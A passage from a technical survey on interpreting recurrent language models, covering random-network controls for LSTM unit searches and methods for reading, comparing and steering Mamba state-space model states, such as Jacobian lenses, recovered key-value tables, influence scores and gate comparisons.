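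$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 untrained networks matches the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, $\hat{p}$ rises to 0.095. Because the comparison uses the best unit from every network, it also accounts for the number of units searched.

An untrained LSTM can produce convincing false candidates. With small random weights and no biases, its forget gates are close to 0.5, so about 3 percent of a cell value remains after five tokens. Recorded states contain almost no noise, so the sign of even this small remainder is clear. If the test sentences repeat a few nouns, many units will appear to encode whether the subject was "key" or "keys". With a different noun in every pair, an untrained word-level network should do no better than the coin-toss calculation predicts, because its random vectors for "key" and "keys" are no more alike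 than those for any other two words. A character-level network, however, receives the same final "s" in most plurals, so some of its units may respond consistently to plurals without training.

A second version of the control keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises only the recurrent weights. If a candidate unit tracks the feature just as well in this network, the feature was already present in the embeddings, and the trained recurrence added nothing. Neither version is much use for ablation, because an untrained network already chooses between "is" and "are" at random and removing a unit can't make it worse. Random units in the trained network remain the better comparison.

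## Comparing states in Mamba and other state-space models

A state-space model such as Mamba also carries a state from token to token, so a user can record the state as the model reads two texts, align the tokens and look for differences. But the state of a current model is tens of thousands of times larger than an LSTM's, too large for displays designed for LSTMs. Recent studies either translate the state into words before comparing it or compare something smaller, such as the gates.

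### The update rule

Each block of a state-space model updates its state $s_t$ and computes an output $y_t$ from the block's input $x_t$:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

$$y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ how the block reads the state out. The last term passes the input straight through. Mamba recomputes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at every token. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) explains that one positive number, the selection gate $\Delta_t$, controls both how much the state decays and how strongly the block writes to it. The block multiplies the old state by $e^{\Delta_t a}$, where $a$ is a learned negative number, and the new input by $\Delta_t$. If $a$ is −1, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old state and a gate of 3 keeps 5 percent.

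An LSTM has separate gates for forgetting and writing, but in Mamba a larger gate both erases more and writes more. Mamba's gates also depend on the current token's representation, not on the block's own previous state. Apart from a short convolution over the last few tokens, earlier words can therefore influence the gates only through the states of lower blocks. Levy and colleagues imposed a similar restriction on an LSTM, and its perplexity hardly changed.

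Each token also has a residual stream, a vector that passes from block to block, and each block adds its output to the vector. Information can move up through the blocks in the residual stream or forward through the text in the states, and a user can record both.

### How many numbers there are

Yarden and colleagues list the dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from Nvidia. It has 56 blocks with 128 heads each, and every head keeps a state matrix of 64 by 128 numbers. The states at one token therefore contain

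$$56 \times 128 \times 64 \times 128 = 58{,}720{,}256$$

numbers, about 45,000 times as many as the 1,300 cell-state values of a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer.

| Recorded values | Numbers per token | One million tokens, at 4 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell states | 1,300 | 5.2 GB |
| Mamba-2 states | 58,720,256 | 235 TB |
| Mamba-2 residual stream, after every block | 229,376 | 918 GB |
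| Mamba-2 selection gates | 7,168 | 29 GB |

The model needs only the latest state to continue reading, so it doesn't store earlier ones. Keeping a copy for every token would take 2.8 GB for even two six-token sentences, compared with 62 kilobytes for the LSTM.

Drawing one line per unit, as LSTMVis does, is unworkable at this scale. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so there would be seven lines for every pixel. Searching automatically for single coordinates is also much harder. If a user kept every coordinate that differed in the same direction in 15 minimal pairs, about 3,600 would pass by chance. It would take 32 pairs to bring the expected number below 0.04.

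### Whether single coordinates still mean anything

In an LSTM, the gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage features to line up with units. Mamba-1 is similar because each coordinate of its state has its own decay rate. In Mamba-2, all the coordinates in a head share one decay rate, so the recurrence itself would work equally well if the head's state and its write and readout vectors were rotated together. The original axes aren't completely arbitrary, however, because Mamba-2 applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of those vectors.

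A head also writes in a way that spreads information out. It multiplies every number in an input vector by every number in a write vector and adds the resulting grid to its state. With an input of (1, 2) and a write vector of (3, −1), it adds

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the first input number from 1 to 2 would change the entire top row. In a real head, the row has 128 coordinates, so a feature carried by one input number would appear in all of them. Some coordinates may still track a feature well, but it is more natural to look for a pattern across the matrix.

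### From Transformer methods to the recurrent state

Researchers first tried methods developed for Transformers. In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested several on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent architecture. They tried steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the output, and the tuned lens, which uses a fixed map to turn an internal vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, among other methods. Some also worked on these models. In the same year, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau copied activations from one run of Mamba into another to find where it recalls facts. The copying had strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, much as others had found in Transformers.

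Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, apply a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to the recurrent state itself. Gurnee and colleagues had introduced it for the residual stream of Transformers. The lens estimates which words would become more likely, at this token or later, if the vector changed slightly. To build one for the state of a given block, Wang and Reid follow these steps:

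1. Run a text through the trained model and flatten the block's state at each token into one long vector $s_t$.
2. Calculate how a small change in each coordinate of $s_t$ would change the final block's residual vectors $z_u$, summed over the current and later tokens. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over tokens and then over texts:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \sum_{u \geq t} z_u}{\partial s_t}\right]$$

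4. To read a new state, multiply it by $J$. This gives a vector in the same coordinates as the final residual stream.
5. Apply the model's own final normalisation and output layer to get a score for every word, and sort the words by score.

They fitted the lenses on 1,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage had at most 128 tokens, and they excluded the first 16 tokens and the last one from the averages. Fitting uses no labels and doesn't change the model.

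In step 2, a change in the state can affect the final block through the current output or by surviving into the next state. Let $q_t$ be the effect through the current output. The total effect $g_t$ follows from working backwards through the text:

$$g_t = q_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

Suppose a block stores a fact in one coordinate, keeps 90 percent of it at each token and uses it only at the third token. Then $q$ is 0, 0 and 1 at the three tokens, while $g$ is 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Wang and Reid fit a lens from $q$ alone as a control, which would give this coordinate no weight until the third token. Sawatzky and colleagues' next-word classifiers had a similar weakness on LSTM cell states.

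The same procedure gives a lens for the residual stream, so both kinds of vector become ranked lists of the same words. A user can then compare two tokens, two blocks or two texts without matching vector coordinates.

The lenses are large. For one block of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model, $J$ would have 4,096 rows and about a million columns, or 4.3 billion numbers. Wang and Reid worked mainly with Mamba models of 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

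Averaging also loses information, because the same change can have different effects in different contexts. In the residual stream of Mamba-2, Wang and Reid found that the average cosine similarity between derivative matrices from different texts was 0.03 at the first block they measured and 0.54 at the last (1 would mean that the matrices pointed in the same direction). An early-block lens may therefore describe neither of two texts very well.

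### What the lens recovers

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on six families of prompts, with 55 to 107 prompts in each. Every prompt has at least one known intermediate concept, a word that should help in reaching the answer but isn't the answer itself. They scored each word by the best rank it reached in any block. The score is close to 1 for rank 1, about 0.5 for rank 10, close to 0 for rank 100, and 0 beyond that. It measures whether the lens finds the concept, not whether the model answers correctly.

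The table shows average scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The joint reading scales the state and residual results to the same length and adds them.

| Task family | Residual stream | State | Joint | State, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
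| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

For the permuted control, Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens. This keeps the same numbers but destroys their match with the lens, so the control measures how often the right word ranks high by chance in any of 63 blocks. The real state scores far higher than the control on most tasks, but on poetry it scores only 0.101 against the control's 0.049.

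The state beats the residual stream on every task. This is less surprising given that a residual vector belongs to one token, while the state accumulates information from the whole text so far. The size of the lead depends on how the residual stream is read. On order of operations, the state leads the Jacobian lens by 0.34 but leads a tuned lens, which scores 0.666, by only 0.13. The logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to the residual vector, scores 0.647. On typo correction, the Jacobian lens is the best of the three residual readings, so the state's lead is at least 0.40 whichever one is used.

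Results were broadly similar in the other models. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of the six families in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3, and four in another. Adding the state and residual readings together beat the residual lens alone on at least five families in every Mamba model.

### Following a word through a text

Ranks also let researchers follow one concept over time. A rank map has a row for each block and a column for each token, and each cell shows the rank of a chosen word. A map for Mamba-2 has 63 rows, so two fit easily on one screen.

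One of Wang and Reid's prompts is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the answer is Canada. The prompt never names Seattle, where the Space Needle stands. At block 28, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every block over the tokens of "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token. The residual stream alone would suggest that the model had lost the city and recomputed it.

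A second prompt, about the birthstone emerald, shows nearly the opposite. "May" rises in the residual stream near the end but never enters the state's top 100, and the model still gives the correct month number, 5. The two examples were selected, so they don't show which pattern is more common.

In a more systematic test, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five in at least one block. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens averaged 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. The residual lens averaged 2.1 in Pythia, a Transformer similar in size to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

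These counts are hard to interpret as a measure of memory. Reading all 63 blocks of Mamba-1 instead of a small subset raised its count from 0.3 to 7.5, so much of the difference between models could come from how many blocks the researchers read. The saved results also include only how many words the lens found, not which ones, so we can't tell whether the seven words were usually the last seven in the list, which would show short-term retention, or were spread over all 80, which would be much more impressive.

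### Steering with the lens

The lens also gives each word a direction in the state, so researchers can test whether moving the state in that direction changes the output. For example, if the model is about to answer "Canada" when asked to name a country, they can move the state from the "Canada" direction towards the "Brazil" direction.

Wang and Reid compared two kinds of edit. Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of the two directions. If the state already leans more towards "Brazil" than "Canada", the swap pushes it the wrong way. Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes towards the target. With $a$ and $b$ as the source and target directions, each of length 1, it replaces the state $s$ with

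$$s + |s \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

An edit counted as successful if the target word entered the model's top five predictions. A harder test required the model to use the new concept in a two-hop question. For example, replacing "Brazil" with "Mexico" in a question about Brazil's language should produce "Spanish".

| Model and edit | Target in top five, state only | Target in top five, state and residual | Two-hop answer, state only | Two-hop answer, state and residual |
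|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, exchange | 1 of 335 | 114 of 335 | 1 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Mamba-2, sign-guarded | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, exchange | 7 of 728 | 207 of 728 | 1 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, sign-guarded | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Sign-guarded steering makes the models name the target most of the time, even when it edits only the state. Random edits of the same size to Mamba-2's state never worked, so the direction of the edit matters. But the two kinds of steering edit differ in size, so the table doesn't show which would work better at equal strength.

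The two-hop results are poor. Each model gave the requested answer once without any edit, so 2 of 90 is almost no improvement. Sign-guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream made Mamba-2 output the new concept itself on 37 of the 90 questions, and Mamba-3 on 74. In one question about an animal's nose, Wang and Reid changed an elephant to a snake, so the requested answer was "tongue". Mamba-3 predicted "tongue" after the state edit alone but "snake" after both edits. Pushing the state towards a word seems effective at making the model output that word, but much less reliable for changing what it is reasoning about.

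### The state as a compressed table

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, explain why a raw state can look like noise even when it stores simple facts. They trained a simplified one-block Mamba on sequences such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", each followed by one of its keys. If the key is "B", for example, the model must return the value 3.

The model solves this with a table of keys and values. A short convolution places each token beside the previous one, so when the model reads "6", it also has "A". It multiplies the vector for the value by the vector for the key and adds the result to the state:

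$$S = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top$$

Multiplying the state by the vector for "B" then returns the value stored with "B", provided the key vectors are at right angles. If every word had its own coordinate, $S$ would be a readable table with a 1 for each fact and 0 elsewhere. That table would need about a million cells for a vocabulary of 1,024 words, so the model compresses the words into shorter vectors that are only approximately at right angles. Retrieval still works, with some interference, but the compressed state looks random.

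Koren and colleagues recover the table of values and keys by multiplying the state on one side by the model's output weights and on the other by the weights that process queries. The facts appear as bright cells in this table. The raw states for "A 6 B 3" and "A 3 B 6" would probably differ almost everywhere, but the recovered tables should differ clearly in only four cells.

This approach should also help compare separately trained models, because their recovered tables would have the same rows and columns even though their raw coordinates don't correspond.

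The required size of the state grows in proportion to the number of facts and only logarithmically with the vocabulary. For a single query, Koren and colleagues predict the probability of correct recall as

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F + N}} - \sqrt{2 \log V}\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $V$ the vocabulary size, $D$ the length of the word vectors, $N$ the length of the compressed keys, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $N$ and $D$ both 32 and 1,024 words, this gives 81 percent for 16 facts and 61 percent for 32. Their trained models followed the formula closely.

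The recovered table comes from a simplified model trained on an artificial task. A pretrained Mamba has dozens of blocks with gates and nonlinear steps between them, so its whole state is unlikely to reduce to a single table.

### How far a token's influence reaches

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, measure how strongly each token can affect a block's later outputs, without trying to read what the state contains. Their Influence Score adds up the effect of token $k$ on its own output and every output after it. In the notation used above, it is approximately

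$$I_k = \sum_{j \geq k} \left\lVert C_j A_j \cdots A_{k+1} B_k \right\rVert$$

For $j = k$, the term is $C_k B_k$, and each later token adds a decay factor to the product. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reviews work that rewrites the recurrence as an attention-like map between tokens, in which the same products appear. The score reduces such a map to one number per token, so a user could plot it under two aligned texts to see which words have more influence in one than in the other.

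Earlier tokens can score higher simply because more outputs follow them. For example, if $B$ and $C$ are always 1 and every decay is 0.5, the first token of a four-token text scores 1.875 and the last scores 1, although the network treats them identically. This effect may partly explain why Mabrok and Zafari find that prompt tokens score higher than the tokens the model generates afterwards. Their abstract describes the position result as a strong recency bias, which is the opposite of earlier tokens scoring higher.

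They also found that the last third of the layers had 6 to 11 times the influence of the first third. This may reflect the scale of the numbers in each layer as much as the layer's importance. Another problem is that the published algorithm uses the selection gate to calculate decay but omits it when calculating the strength of the write. The write strength it calculates for a token is therefore no higher when the token opens the gate wide, even though the gate can determine whether the model retains the token at all.

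### Comparing the gates on two nearly identical prompts

Yarden and colleagues showed how much the gate matters by comparing two versions of a prompt. Each version names a person, gives a phonebook and then asks for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model only needs to recognise the right entry when it arrives, rather than remember the whole phonebook. The only difference between the versions is that one has the word "target" before the relevant entry.

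The extra word more than doubled the accuracy of Nvidia's Mamba-2 model on long phonebooks. To find out why, Yarden and colleagues compared the model's internal activity with and without the word. The word can shift later tokens by one or two places, so they aligned the two inputs by the ten digits of the phone number instead of by absolute position. This is easy because the tokenizer always splits a phone number into ten single digits.

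In a variant with professions instead of phone numbers, probes recovered the target's profession from the state more accurately and in earlier layers when the prompt contained the flag. With the flag, the gates in the phonebook version also separated the target's digits from other people's more clearly. Yarden and colleagues then ran the model on the unflagged phonebook prompt but replaced the gates at the target's ten digits with those from the flagged prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse replacement lowered it to the unflagged level. This is strong evidence that the flag improves accuracy by changing those gates.

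They also found that without the flag, a probe needed nearly ten layers to identify the target entry from the residual stream, compared with one or two layers with it. The gates took several more layers to reflect the same information. By then, the model had passed some of the layers where writing the number to the state would have helped.

Gates are practical to compare because each block has only one per head. In the Nvidia model, that is 128 numbers per token, few enough for a line plot or a heat map. The gates show when a block writes and how much it forgets, but not what it writes, so a user would still need a probe or a lens for the content.

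### What a lens cannot show

A vocabulary lens works best for concepts that are single words, but the classic discoveries in LSTMs were mostly of features that no particular word names, such as being inside a quotation or 40 characters into a line. The lens might show an open quotation indirectly by ranking a closing quotation mark higher, and a plural subject by ranking "are" above "is", but other causes could produce the same rankings. When Wang and Reid tested whether the lens revealed a line count, the correct number ranked first in 9 percent of cases for Mamba-1's state and in none for Mamba-2's.

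A ranked list also doesn't show which words are connected. If one text gives Jane the number 5 and John the number 7, and another swaps them, the lens may list the same names and digits for both. Koren and colleagues' table would show the difference because it keeps keys and values on separate axes. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) takes another approach, training a second network on the states to study what Mamba's state forgets.

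The model also may not use a word that can be read from its state. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in all 33 blocks of the middle half of the network. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The residual stream could have supplied the same information, but there is still no evidence that the model relies on those directions in the state.

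### Available software

None of these four studies describes an interactive viewer like LSTMVis or RNNVis. Yarden and colleagues and Koren and colleagues have released their code. Wang and Reid describe accompanying code and plan to release their results publicly, and Mabrok and Zafari promise to release their code. Other developers may have built a viewer for Mamba states, but users of these methods will probably have to write scripts and draw the plots themselves.

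A user who can get the older tool LSTMVis running could load the 128 gates of one Mamba-2 block and search a corpus for places where the same heads open together. Wang and Reid's saved ranks would suit a simple heat map. For Mamba-2, the ranks cover every token of 541 prompts in every block Wang and Reid read, with separate values for the state, the residual stream and the two combined.
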